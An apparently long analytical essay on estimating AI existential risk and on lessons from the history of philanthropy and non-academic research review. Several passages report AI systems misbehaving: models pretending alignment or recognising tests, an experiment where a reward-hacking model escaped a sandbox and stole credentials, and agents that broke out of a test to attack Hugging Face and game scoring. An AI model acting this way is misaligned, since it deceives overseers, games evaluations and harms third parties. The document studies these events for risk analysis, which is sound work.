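Carlsmith found this premise hard to judge. Developers train AI by searching for a system that scores well on some measure of behaviour, without directly choosing or understanding its objectives, so they may get a system that scores well for the wrong reasons. But training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and researchers had fifty years to make progress. A misaligned system could look attractive by pretending to be aligned, but only if it cared about being released and nobody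 caught it. Even without such deception, a developer might release a misaligned system out of overconfidence, or knowingly take the risk because the system was so profitable.

The argument also assumes that AI systems with many different goals would all find power useful. Some researchers have tried to prove mathematical versions of this claim. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to such proofs and applies them to two of the best-known models. His criticism weakens one source of support for the argument, but Carlsmith doesn't rely on a theorem in his report and instead argues informally that plans usually go better with more money, computers and influence.

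Carlsmith called his 5% estimate "highly-unstable". When he entered low and high values for every premise, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his best guess varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%. Raising the probabilities of the first five premises by no more than twelve percentage points each, to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, is enough to double the total.

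### What the reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy invited outside reviews of the report. Carlsmith published them in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), along with each reviewer's probabilities, and later added two more reviewers.

| Reviewer | Alignment difficulty (premise 3) | Catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | 95% | Over 77% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 75% | 65% |
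| Eli Lifland | 75% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 65% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 70% | 9% |
| Christian Tarsney | 50% | 3.5% |
| David Wallace | 30% | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 80% | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 40% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 15% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | No answer | Under 0.001% |
| David Thorstad | 0.1% | 0.00002% |

Soares's 95% assumes only that APS systems are possible, while the others also assume strong incentives to build them.

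The median reviewer gave a 65% chance that aligned systems would be much harder to build than misaligned ones, compared with Carlsmith's 40%, but gave a lower chance of catastrophe than he did, just under 3%. The anonymous engineer thought it 80% likely that aligned systems would be much harder to build, but gave only a 10% chance that misaligned systems would do a trillion dollars of damage, expecting early failures to prompt people to act. Wallace's overall estimate of the risk was low mainly because he gave APS systems only a 10% chance of arriving by 2070.

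Alignment difficulty therefore explains only part of the disagreement. If Carlsmith had kept his other figures but used Garfinkel's 15% for the third premise, his total would have been 1.9%. With the engineer's 80%, it would have been 10%, about five times as high. The reviewers' totals differ far more, by a factor of nearly 200 even without the two lowest.

The superforecasters' estimates show more clearly where people disagree. Multiplying the first four premises gives a 13.5% chance of a trillion-dollar failure on Carlsmith's figures and about 10% on the superforecasters'. Including the fifth premise lowers these to 5.4% and 0.5%. Both expected alignment to be a serious problem, but the superforecasters were much more confident that people would contain the failures.

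Carlsmith moved his estimate only slightly towards theirs. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, their accuracy on such long-range questions was unproven, and he thought the last premise was largely a matter of ethics. But he accepted that if higher numbers from them would have raised his estimate, lower ones should reduce it.

### Do long chains push the total down?

Several reviewers objected to multiplying so many premises. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the mistake the "multiple stage fallacy". People hesitate to give any single step a very high probability, so each extra step lowers the total. Someone who thinks six steps are each 95% likely should arrive at 74%, but will get 26% if caution makes them write 80% for each step.

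People may also forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened when they estimate the probability of a later one. If misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, governments and companies are probably responding badly, so the next step should be more likely in that world than it looks today. A catastrophe could also happen without all six premises being true, for instance if someone builds such a system out of curiosity. Carlsmith agreed with this last point and said he would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

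He replied to the rest that shorter arguments can leave the same steps unstated. A single premise such as "AI takes over" still requires someone to build the system, release it and fail to stop it. To check his answer, he reduced the argument to three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and got 5% again. This is a weak test because, as he admits, he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

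In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gave the same three premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He thought even this was a little low because of the multiple stage fallacy, but the number of steps can't explain most of his disagreement with Carlsmith. He expects that once an AI system's thinking passes some level of quality, the system could very suddenly become able to overpower everyone. Carlsmith questioned one of his examples, advanced nanotechnology, because other inventions, such as aircraft, started out crude and improved gradually. But Carlsmith also found it plausible that abilities could rise sharply from one AI model to a much larger one.

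Some evidence suggests that the format affects the estimate. The superforecasters' median probabilities for the premises multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave directly. Part of that gap may come from combining medians given by different people. Kokotajlo's own probabilities for the premises also multiply to less than the total he gave, 44% compared with 65%.

Soares and Lifland also objected that a chain could just as well describe how things go right. Suppose a good outcome requires researchers to solve alignment in time, every leading developer to use the solution, and nobody to remove the safeguards later. If each is 80% likely given the ones before, the chance that all three happen is 51%, which leaves a 49% chance of failure. Carlsmith restated his argument in positive terms, but in his version humanity is safe if any one of the six premises is false. Neither way of writing the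 chain is neutral, so it is worth estimating the risk both ways and investigating any large difference.

### What AI researchers say in surveys

In September 2026, the research group AI Impacts published a survey of AI researchers from December 2024. According to Smartmania's Czech news report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, one question asked for the chance of human extinction or a permanent and severe weakening of humanity. The 1,489 respondents gave a mean of 18% and a median of 10%, which implies that the higher half of the answers averaged between 26% and 36%.

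Only about a tenth of the people contacted took part, so their mean of 18% may not represent the whole group. If the rest would have averaged 5%, the mean for everyone would be about 6%. Each answer also combines several judgements, as Carlsmith's total does. A researcher might say 10% because they think alignment is easy but developers are reckless, or because they think it is very hard but powerful AI is a long way off.

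In a newer survey about policy, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). Some may think alignment is hard, but others could be worried about misuse or jobs.

Interviews with people inside the companies are more detailed but less representative. Palisade Research, a non-profit, filmed 22 current and former employees of leading AI companies and has released 12 of the interviews. Palisade says that it found people through its own contacts and that safety staff are over-represented. Smartmania reports that Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about a half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. As a reviewer for Carlsmith, Nanda had earlier given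 a 9% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. Extinction is a narrower event than existential catastrophe, so his pessimism may have grown by more than the difference between the two figures.

### Three observations from 2026

The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) describes companies using AI agents to do market research and negotiate contracts. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September that the risk from available models was low. An optimist can point out that training methods have kept up as systems have become far more capable since 2023. But a pessimist would expect the same results so far, because a system too weak to take power has little reason to try.

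Hubinger himself is more pessimistic. The Financial Express article *‘AI could kill all humans’* quotes his estimate of a "greater than 10% chance" that AI kills everyone within a decade. He said researchers had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and were not clearly on track to find one. So he accepts the good news about present models but doesn't think it is much evidence about later ones.

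Anthropic published a more worrying experiment in August. Its researchers trained a model in an environment where it could exploit weaknesses in the reward system to score well without doing the task as intended. During later cybersecurity tests, the model broke out of a simulated sandbox, stole credentials and attacked infrastructure to complete its assignment. An optimist would say this is how safety research should work, because the researchers caused the fault on purpose, saw the results in a simulation and learned what kind of training to avoid. A pessimist would worry that real training environments also have weaknesses, which developers did not intend and may not notice.

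The third event happened in the real world in July, when OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated cybersecurity test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Smartmania, citing an investigation by METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI's invitation, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored and game it.

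On the optimistic reading, the agents wanted a better score rather than power over people, and investigators could work out what had happened by reading their messages. The incident was also a warning shot, an early failure that alerts people while they can still act. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower AI development, the kind of response Carlsmith hoped such failures would produce. On the pessimistic reading, the isolation failed and hundreds of agents cooperated in an attack nobody had asked for. Irving thought the companies' response was inadequate because each could stop without waiting for the others.

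Some specialists have become more worried. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a lead author of early work on learning from human feedback, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

### Why good news moves people so little

Suppose a new model passes all its safety tests. Someone thinks this had a 90% chance of happening if alignment is easy and a 60% chance if it is hard. If they started at 50%, Bayes' theorem gives:

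odds that alignment is easy = 1 × (0.9 ÷ 0.6) = 1.5

A clean set of results moves someone who started at a probability of 50% to only 60%. Someone who started at 10% moves to 14%, and someone who started at 90% moves to 93%.

The 60% pass rate in the hard world could arise if half the models can tell when people are testing them and behave well enough to pass 90% of the time, while the other half can't tell and pass 30% of the time. If researchers could stop models from recognising tests, the chance of a pass in the hard world would fall to 30%, and the same good result would raise the person's estimate from 50% to 75%. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which breaks Carlsmith's argument into narrower claims, lists as a separate claim that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use.

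On the same assumptions, a failed test is more informative than a passed one. Failure has a 10% chance if alignment is easy and a 40% chance if it is hard, so it lowers the person's probability that alignment is easy from 50% to 20%. This doesn't apply to failures that researchers set out to produce, as in Anthropic's experiment, because those are likely whether alignment is easy or hard. The Hugging Face attack may be better evidence. Someone who thinks it was twice as likely if alignment is hard should lower their probability that alignment is easy from 50% to 33%.

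Repeating a test helps only if the results are independent. Five independent passes would raise a 50% estimate to 88%, but if all five models passed because they recognised the test, the last four passes add almost nothing. People can also disagree about the likelihoods. A pessimist who thinks any dangerous model would recognise the test gives a pass the same 90% chance in both worlds, so a pass gives them no reason to change their estimate.

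### What evidence would separate the two views?

A more useful observation would be likely if alignment is easy and unlikely if it is hard. Researchers can look for one by having one team hide faults in some models and another team try to find them. If five of ten models are faulty, a team that knows the number but guesses which ones has a 1 in 252 chance of getting them all right. Suppose the team has an 80% chance of success if alignment is easy and a 20% chance if it is hard. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that alignment is easy would then raise that to 80% after a success. But planted faults may be easier to find than faults that arise by accident. If that raises the chance of success when alignment is hard to 50%, the same person would only go up to 62%.

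Researchers could also repeat the exercise on each new generation of models. If they found 90% of the hidden faults in one generation, 70% in the next and 50% in the one after, faults would be getting harder to find faster than the tools were improving, even if every model on the market behaved well. A steady 90% would support the optimists. Anthropic already does some similar research, looking for the limits of its alignment methods and studying whether they will work on more capable systems.

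Optimists and pessimists would learn more if they wrote down how likely they thought each result was before seeing it. Their readings of the Hugging Face attack both sound reasonable, partly because people can explain almost any event afterwards. An optimist who had put the chance of such an attack at 5% would have more to explain than one who had put it at 50%.

Even good tests on weaker systems can't show directly what a system would do once it was strong enough to seize power. Carlsmith notes that a misaligned system with long-term goals might behave well long after its release, until seizing power was worth the risk of being caught. Anthropic similarly warned in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist.

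## What lessons can be drawn from the history of philanthropy?

A funder who wants to support AI alignment has to decide whether to give before anyone can show how hard the problem is. Earlier donors also paid for research in fields that hardly existed, and some became famous for the results. Their history might show whether a donor can start a field of research, change government policy, or prepare decades ahead for an event that may never happen.

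No experiment can settle these questions. A proper trial would take a large number of young fields, fund half of them at random and wait thirty years. Historians can study only what happened, and the grants coincided with wars, elections and funding from other sources, so the effects of the grants are hard to isolate.

### The history-of-philanthropy project

Open Philanthropy's *Philanthropy’s Success Stories* reports that Karnofsky looked for writing on the history of philanthropy in 2012 and found little of interest. Most books on philanthropy were how-to guides, and few of the histories listed cases where foundations had succeeded or failed, so GiveWell decided to pay someone to compile this history. Open Philanthropy's *GiveWell’s History of Philanthropy/Philanthropy Journalism Project*, the plan for 2013, suggested listing the 20 most important successes of the last 25 years and 20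 major failures, with detailed case studies of both.

GiveWell hired Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, for a project that Open Philanthropy later took over. Open Philanthropy's *History of Philanthropy* lists nine commissioned case studies, four by Soskis and the rest by Tamara Mann Tweel, Suzanne Kahn and Paul Rubinson. The subjects include marriage equality, the price of HIV drugs and nuclear proliferation. Open Philanthropy also gave the Urban Institute, a think tank, $265,833 for about six to eight further studies. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025 and still commissions such work.

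The published list includes no survey of failures. Open Philanthropy says it focused on cases that seemed, at first glance, to be strong examples of philanthropy having a major impact.

Soskis tried to write as detailed a narrative of each case as the records allowed. He used foundation reports, earlier histories and interviews to trace how a grant led to a study, a meeting or a campaign, and how that led to a result. He also asked what would have happened without the grant. In *An Update on Open Philanthropy’s History of Philanthropy Project*, Soskis (2015) warns that much of the literature favours the groups that made the final push for a law over the funders who had prepared the way.

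The more important a law is, the more groups work on it, and the harder it becomes to say what any one of them achieved. He ran into this problem when he studied the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010. Nearly everyone he interviewed was fairly sure that philanthropy had helped to pass the act, but they struggled to explain how.

Closer study can also show that philanthropists deserve less credit for a success than they have been given. In the 1980s two foundations spent $25 million on 19 local coalitions that provided health care to homeless people, and in 1987 Congress included the programme in a law on homelessness. Hassenfeld (2014), in *The First Case Study from Our History of Philanthropy Project*, writes that people had repeatedly described this to GiveWell as one of philanthropy's most clear-cut successes. Soskis still gave the foundations considerable credit,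 but he found that campaigners had been pressing Congress to act since early in the decade, and that the programme was available as a model when they succeeded.

### How new fields grow

In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) looked at eight fields and movements: bioethics, cryonics, molecular nanotechnology, neoliberalism, the conservative legal movement, and American geriatrics, environmentalism and animal advocacy. He chose them mostly because they resembled research on AI risk as it stood in mid-2016, or because good histories were available. He concluded that people have already tried most of the obvious ways to build a field, such as workshops, fellowships, professorships and research centres, and that these often work.

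Muehlhauser studied bioethics most closely. Until the 1960s, American doctors were the accepted authorities on medical ethics. Heart transplants and research scandals then raised questions that most doctors didn't want to spend time on, so theologians and philosophers took them up. The Rockefeller and Kennedy foundations helped pay for the first two major institutes. When courts and government commissions needed experts in the 1970s, the bioethicists were ready. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but 84% of schools did by 1984. Muehlhauser estimates the early funding at $10–20 million.

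He thinks the field would have grown much more slowly without this money, but says it is hard to know. In one of the histories he used, Robert Baker compares the United States with Europe, where doctors faced the same new technologies but their professional bodies kept control of medical ethics, and bioethicists had much less influence. This suggests that the American grants worked partly because doctors had left a gap in medical ethics. A donor who made similar grants in a field with active authorities might achieve much less. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the money, though, because it leaves out what European donors spent.

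Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology grew slowly. Cryonics is the preservation of bodies at low temperatures in the hope that future medicine can revive them, and molecular nanotechnology is a proposal to use tiny machines to build things atom by atom. Early advocates of both sought publicity before they had done much technical work, and they disparaged established scientists in neighbouring fields, who then shut them out. Muehlhauser is very uncertain whether the advocates' behaviour made much difference, and both fields may have stayed small because their central ideas are not feasible. The two cases therefore give a funder of AI safety only weak grounds for concluding that technical work should come before publicity.

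The conservative legal movement is a better comparison because it failed at first and then succeeded. Its early law firms were organised by region and depended on local businesses, which dropped their conservative principles whenever those threatened profits. A report written for the Scaife Foundation in 1980 criticised this approach, and donors moved their money to national organisations and work in universities. The movement did much better afterwards. The cause and many of the donors were the same in both periods, but the country also elected Ronald Reagan in 1980, which must have helped.

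Neoliberals also planned decades ahead. A small group of scholars met in 1938 to revive economic liberalism, and by 1980 their ideas dominated economic policy in the United States and the United Kingdom. Muehlhauser suspects these ideas may have succeeded mainly because they benefited large companies and rich people, who could afford to promote them. Work on extinction risk has no such natural donors, since many of the people who would benefit have not been born.

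Muehlhauser warns that his account of bioethics "might be substantially wrong", because he only read or skimmed a few histories. He thinks his impressions of the other fields are even more likely to be mistaken.

### Securing Soviet nuclear weapons

The Nunn–Lugar programme is a rare case in which philanthropy may have reduced a catastrophic risk. In 1991 the collapsing Soviet Union had about 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. Under the programme, the United States paid to secure and dismantle many of them. Soskis (2013), in *Nunn-Lugar Report*, reviews the evidence on how the programme began and cites a count of 7,514 warheads dismantled or eliminated by the end of 2009.

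The Carnegie Corporation of New York had funded research on avoiding nuclear war since 1983. In 1989 the MacArthur Foundation gave $5 million for related research to the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. Carnegie's grants also supported Ashton Carter and his Harvard colleagues, who wrote a report on how a collapsing Soviet Union could lose control of its weapons. Carnegie Corporation of New York (2012) describes its role as "laying the groundwork" for the programme. The law itself took only a few weeks:

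| Date in 1991 | Event |
|---|---|
| August | After a failed coup, Senator Sam Nunn visits Moscow and comes home worried about the weapons |
| 13 November | Nunn and Representative Les Aspin withdraw a bill to help the Soviet Union, for lack of support |
| 19 November | Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, brings Carter to brief Nunn and Senator Richard Lugar, and their staff start drafting a new bill |
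| 21 November | Carter briefs 16 senators over breakfast |
| 25 November | The Senate passes the bill by 86 votes to 8 |
| 12 December | President Bush signs it |

Nunn and Lugar called this the most abrupt change in Senate opinion they had experienced. Several accounts treat the withdrawn bill as a kind of scientific control, because Congress wouldn't accept the plan before hearing Carter but accepted it afterwards.

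But other things changed besides Carter's briefing. Nunn, a Democrat, had gained a Republican partner. The senators now presented the money as a way to protect Americans, whereas critics had seen the first bill as foreign aid. Soviet officials had also come to Washington between late October and mid-November to ask for help. The Commonwealth Club, a public-affairs forum in California, credits the idea to scholars whose main funder was Carnegie. Lugar later suggested that warnings from Russian leaders had prompted the law.

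Nunn had been worried since August, and his staff and Lugar's were already working on a similar plan. Soskis thinks Nunn might have passed such a law without the grants, but almost certainly not as quickly. The grants may therefore have brought protection some months earlier, at a time when the Soviet state was dissolving. This could have been extremely valuable, but nobody can show that a weapon would have gone missing in those months.

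Soskis found better evidence here than in the other cases he had reviewed, but he had worked only from a web search and could not find MacArthur's internal reports. Much of the evidence also came from participants and funders, whose memories are not always reliable. Carter and his colleague William Perry, for example, wrongly dated the Senate vote to 28 November, which was Thanksgiving Day. That error is harmless, but historians rely on the same people's memories to judge who persuaded whom. Soskis proposed comparing Carter's report with the text of the law and interviewing the staff who drafted it. If specific provisions appeared first in the report, that would be stronger evidence than anyone's recollection.

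Other grants for nuclear security have achieved less than Nunn–Lugar, so a donor who judged by that case alone would expect far too much from the next grant. *Civil Society and Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Onderco, 2025) reports on a Carnegie-funded project that produced more than 40 interviews with activists, researchers and funders. The W. Alton Jones Foundation, which had supported some of the research behind Nunn–Lugar, stopped funding nuclear security in the 1990s because it saw few chances to change policy. The Hewlett and MacArthur foundations left more recently, for lack of measurable progress. Onderco concludes that civil society has built useful networks this century but has done little to directly reduce the risk that someone uses nuclear weapons.

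### The Green Revolution

The most famous success, the Green Revolution, has weaker documentation. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the farming research in poor countries that led to it, and Norman Borlaug, a plant scientist on the foundation's staff, developed high-yielding wheat. Open Philanthropy's 2016 essay on hits-based giving used the Green Revolution as its first example of a philanthropic "hit" and quoted Wikipedia's statement that people credit it with saving over a billion lives. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* repeated the figure in 2025 as "roughly one billion". Yet the Green Revolution is not among the nine case studies the organisation commissioned.

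Even if the figure is right, it measures the effect of the whole Green Revolution, to which farmers, governments and other plant breeders also contributed. The effect of Rockefeller's money depends on how much later the new crops would have arrived without it. Suppose, for illustration, that they saved a billion people at a steady rate over 40 years, and that somebody else would have developed them five years later. The foundation's contribution would then be five years' worth of lives, or 125 million. With a delay of one year, it would be 25 million.

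Either number would make this one of the best grants in history, so it would still look good after a very large discount. Most grants have much less room for error. If a donor thinks a policy grant saved 10,000 lives, but the government would have made the same change six months later without the grant, most of the apparent benefit could disappear.

### Why successes alone teach so little

Suppose a historian studies ten famous successes and finds that in eight of them the funder supported the work for at least ten years. This looks like a good argument for patience, but it depends on how many failures also had long support. If there were 90 failures, the historian might find any of these:

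| Failures with long support | Success rate with long support | Success rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| 36 of 90 | 8 of 44 (18%) | 2 of 56 (4%) |
| 72 of 90 | 8 of 80 (10%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| 81 of 90 | 8 of 89 (9%) | 2 of 11 (18%) |

Someone who studies only the ten successes can't tell whether patience helps, because that depends on how many of the failures also had long support. If 40% did, patience looks valuable. If 80% did, it makes no difference, and if 90% did, impatient funders succeeded twice as often.

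One of Open Philanthropy's own lessons comes from looking at successes. Its staff were surprised by how many successful non-profits funders had started, because they had expected funders mostly to support other people's plans. This is good evidence that funders can start successful organisations, but to judge whether they should, one would also need to count the organisations they started that closed or achieved nothing.

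Failures are harder to study because people write less about them. A historian could reduce this problem by choosing cases before looking at the results, such as every grant a foundation made in one field over ten years. MacArthur made seven grants to Brookings between December 1984 and December 1989, and the last paid for much of the research in the Nunn–Lugar story. Studying all seven would show whether that grant was typical, though the historian would still have to judge what each one achieved.

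### From history to hits-based giving

Open Philanthropy used the history of philanthropy to support hits-based giving, in which a few very large successes make up for many failures. In its simplest example, one $1 million grant is certain to prevent 500 deaths, while another has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and otherwise achieves nothing. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, so the funder should value them equally. Its historical examples included the Green Revolution and the contraceptive pill. One donor, Katharine McCormick, reportedly paid for all the crucial early research on the pill.

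The average depends on both the size of a success and its probability, and histories of successes are informative only about the size. Suppose a funder could give $1 million to a project that would save a million lives if it worked. To match the reliable grant, it needs only a 1 in 2,000 chance of working:

500 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.0005

Suppose a long shot would save a million lives if it succeeded, and a reliable grant would save 500. If the long shot's chance of success is 1 in 1,000, it saves 1,000 lives on average and is twice as good as the reliable grant, but if the chance is 1 in 10,000, it saves 100 and is only a fifth as good. The funder would have to distinguish between those two chances, and the history of the Green Revolution doesn't help them do so.

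Open Philanthropy acknowledged in a footnote that people may remember the successes and forget the failures. It replied that its examples did not come from a huge pool, since each donor, before making the gift, would probably have been on a short list of the most prominent philanthropists interested in the same issue. This is a fair point about any single issue. If McCormick was one of five major donors interested in contraception, there can't have been hundreds of others who failed and were forgotten. But Open Philanthropy also chose the issues in hindsight. If there were 200 issues with five major donors each, three great successes would be a success rate of 3 in 1,000 donors.

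Some of the arguments for hits-based giving don't depend on these histories. Foundations don't have to satisfy voters or shareholders, so they can support strange ideas, and other funders have probably already supported the ideas with strong evidence and wide appeal. Open Philanthropy also compared itself to venture capitalists, who make most of their money from a few companies. The comparison is useful, but investors can measure their returns in dollars, while a foundation often can't tell how much good a grant did, even years later.

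The 2025 version is more cautious. Coefficient Giving suspects that its models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and accepts this as a practical reason to favour lower-risk grants. It also spreads its money across several views of what matters most, a policy it calls worldview diversification.

It counts among its successes early support for David Baker's work on using AI to design proteins, which helped him win a Nobel Prize in 2024, and campaigns that persuaded more than 2,700 companies to promise to stop using eggs from caged hens. Its disappointments include research on genetically altering mosquitoes to stop malaria, which has advanced the science but not yet saved lives, and advocacy for pandemic preparedness after COVID-19, most of which failed to secure the proposed government funding.

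These are also selected examples, so they don't give a success rate. But Coefficient Giving has a complete list of its grants, and its staff forecast their chances of success and track the results, so it could count how many long shots succeeded. The count would be least useful for catastrophic risk. If thirty years pass without a severe pandemic, that won't show which biosecurity grants helped, because a grant that achieved nothing would have been followed by the same thirty years.

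## Why is so much of this research done outside universities, and how is it checked?

Open Philanthropy paid for histories of philanthropy because scholars had written little that a funder could use. Much research on catastrophic risk began in the same way, when a foundation, company or institute could not find the answer it wanted in the academic literature. These organisations do not have to submit their results to a journal, so they need other ways to find mistakes.

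### What universities reward

When Karnofsky hears an idea for research, he asks which existing institution would be likely to take it up. He told Wiblin and Harris that companies and governments have their own reasons to study some questions, and that many think tanks write with governments in mind. That leaves universities as the obvious place to study questions that matter to the world but have no client. Yet he believes that universities mainly reward new insights. A funder more often needs someone to criticise existing studies, combine them and say what to do, and an academic gains little prestige from that work.

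For instance, Karnofsky might once have expected development economists to work out whether bednets, deworming or cash transfers help the most people per dollar, but he found very little such work. One study might estimate the effect of deworming, but few researchers tried to repeat it. The question of when powerful AI might arrive was even more neglected. An expert whose job is to build better image classifiers has no reason to ask how much computing the human brain does, and in 2018 Karnofsky knew of nobody who had made a career of forecasting AI timelines. Much of the best analysis he had seen came from people working informally in their spare time.

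Karnofsky also gave a historical reason. Universities took shape when scientists could hardly predict the next breakthrough and most breakthroughs turned out well. Universities are good at producing discoveries, but few academics have the job of asking beforehand whether a discovery will be dangerous.

### Roodman's review of prisons and crime

Karnofsky's main example came from Open Philanthropy's own work. Open Philanthropy was funding groups that wanted to reduce incarceration in the United States, where the rate had risen from 174 per 100,000 people in 1970 to 673 in 2015. These grants could do harm if prisons prevented a lot of crime. David Roodman had the job of investigating whether they did, a question he summed up as "what if we're wrong?" in *Reasonable Doubt* (2017).

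For *The impacts of incarceration on crime* (2017), Roodman reviewed about three dozen studies, choosing only ones that used randomised experiments or something close to them, such as courts that assign cases to judges at random. For eight of these, he obtained or reconstructed the data and computer code and reran the analysis. He found significant statistical problems in seven and substantially reinterpreted four of the studies.

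He concluded that tougher sentences hardly deter crime. People in prison can't commit crimes outside it, but time in prison tends to make them commit more after their release. He estimated that these effects roughly cancel out, so that imprisoning somewhat fewer people would leave crime outside prison unchanged. He called this estimate uncertain. He also found that even if the evidence is read as showing that prison does reduce crime, imprisoning more people would be unlikely to make society better off.

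Karnofsky recalled that Roodman had found fatal flaws in about half of the best studies. That roughly fits the eight studies Roodman re-analysed, four of which needed major reinterpretation, but he couldn't examine the others as closely. Even if the eight were a random sample, the share of all such studies needing major reinterpretation could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 84%.

By February 2018 a large number of journals had rejected the review, starting with the most prestigious. Karnofsky attributed this to academic taste, because the review offered no new statistical method or theory of why people commit crimes. He may well be right, but he ran the organisation that employed Roodman, and he didn't say what reasons the editors gave. The review's length, more than 130 pages in full, may also have counted against it, and prestigious journals reject most of what they receive.

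The economics blog Marginal Revolution was warmer about the review, calling it "absolutely tremendous" in *The Roodman Replication* (2017). Alex Tabarrok, one of the blog's two main writers, had commented on a draft, so the blog was not completely independent. But Roodman had also re-examined one of Tabarrok's studies, which could have made Tabarrok a hostile reader.

Twenty-three people commented on full or partial drafts, and most of them had written studies that Roodman was reviewing. Few journal articles get so many expert readers before publication. One of the other commenters, Chloe Cockburn, ran the grants that the review was meant to test. Roodman could decide which comments to act on, whereas a journal's editor could have required him to make changes.

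Seven of the eight studies Roodman could check had problems, which left him doubtful about social science in general. He saw little reason to trust the studies he couldn't check. He concluded that journals don't scrutinize papers closely enough for policymakers' needs, and suggested that reviews like his could provide the extra scrutiny.

### What universities do contribute

Wiblin objected that academics publish plenty of practical papers, for instance on whether chocolate prevents cancer. Karnofsky admitted he was generalising, but said such work has low prestige and often little funding, and that good critical reviews of it are even rarer. This varies by field; medicine, for example, has Cochrane, whose review of bednet trials gave GiveWell its starting point. Academics also write textbooks and survey articles, which their colleagues often cite heavily, but usually only once a subject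 has students and courses. That is too late for a funder interested in a field that hardly exists.

Universities also study catastrophic risk directly. Marani and colleagues' work on four centuries of epidemics is academic research, and Beard's review of methods came from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Oxford housed the Future of Humanity Institute until 2024. Open Philanthropy helped fund that institute, so research done at a university is not necessarily independent of the foundations.

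Karnofsky wanted universities to do more, and told Wiblin and Harris that he hoped to see a major academic field devoted to preventing AI accidents. His argument is therefore mostly about what academics choose to study under their present incentives, and a funder can change some of those incentives by paying for posts and research.

### Who does the rest

Foundations, independent institutes, AI companies, online forums and individual writers now do much of this research. Each can do something that a university department seldom can:

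| Who | What they can do | What could distort the result |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations | Order a study because a grant depends on it | They may have made similar grants already |
| Independent institutes | Keep a team on one practical question for years | They may depend on one or two funders |
| AI companies | Experiment on unreleased models with great computing power | They sell the models |
| Online forums | Publish work at once and collect replies within hours | Readers concentrate on whatever is popular |
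| Independent writers | Criticise anyone without asking an employer or funder | They have little time and no editor |

These groups overlap. Karnofsky thought leading AI laboratories strongly influence whether other researchers take safety seriously, so Open Philanthropy made a major grant to OpenAI, then a non-profit, and he took a seat on its board. That gave the foundation a close view of OpenAI's work but made it harder for Karnofsky to comment on the laboratory as an outsider.

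### Substitutes for journal review

Before a journal accepts a paper, the editor sends it to other academics, who usually stay anonymous and can ask for changes. This makes authors answer critics they might prefer to ignore. Researchers outside universities can post their work without this review, but they have adopted several substitutes for it.

Some researchers and funders outside universities invite reviewers and publish their comments. Open Philanthropy did this with Joe Carlsmith's report on AI, so readers could see how far the reviewers disagreed with him. Luca Righetti published his reviewers' estimates of bioterrorism deaths alongside his own, although theirs were much lower. A journal's readers seldom learn how far the referees disagreed with the main result. But outside journals, authors or their employers usually choose the reviewers, who can't stop publication.

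An organisation can also check its own work. Open Philanthropy explained in an early post that, for most of its public pages, a staff member who had not helped write the page checked that each statement was properly supported. Readers could follow the footnotes for any claim they questioned. The post's author doubted that any reader checked most of the claims, but thought occasional checks were enough to keep the organisation credible.

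Occasional checks can work well. If a page makes 100 claims and five are wrong, a reader who checks ten at random has a 42% chance of finding at least one error. Five readers who each check ten claims, chosen independently, have a 93% chance between them. In practice, readers tend to check the same few surprising claims, so an error in a dull one can last for years. Checking that a calculation's inputs match their footnotes also won't reveal a mistake in the calculation itself.

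Authors can also put probabilities on future events and later publish how the predictions turned out. Karnofsky praised the blog Slate Star Codex for doing this every year on subjects its author was not an expert in. After a few years, readers can check the author's calibration.

Betting discourages people from exaggerating their views because they could lose money. Suppose one person gives a 70% chance that a new pandemic will begin by 2030 and another gives 20%. If each stakes $100 at even odds, the first expects to gain $40 and the second $60, so both should accept. A critic who refuses such a bet may have been overstating the disagreement, though some people dislike gambling. Bets work only for events that happen soon, so they are little help in deciding whose view of 2100 to trust.

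### The critique of *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027* in April 2025 and offered to pay people who found mistakes in it. *AI 2027* is a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, supported by five research appendices. It had almost a million visitors within weeks. The project says hundreds of people reviewed the text before publication, though some saw only parts of it.

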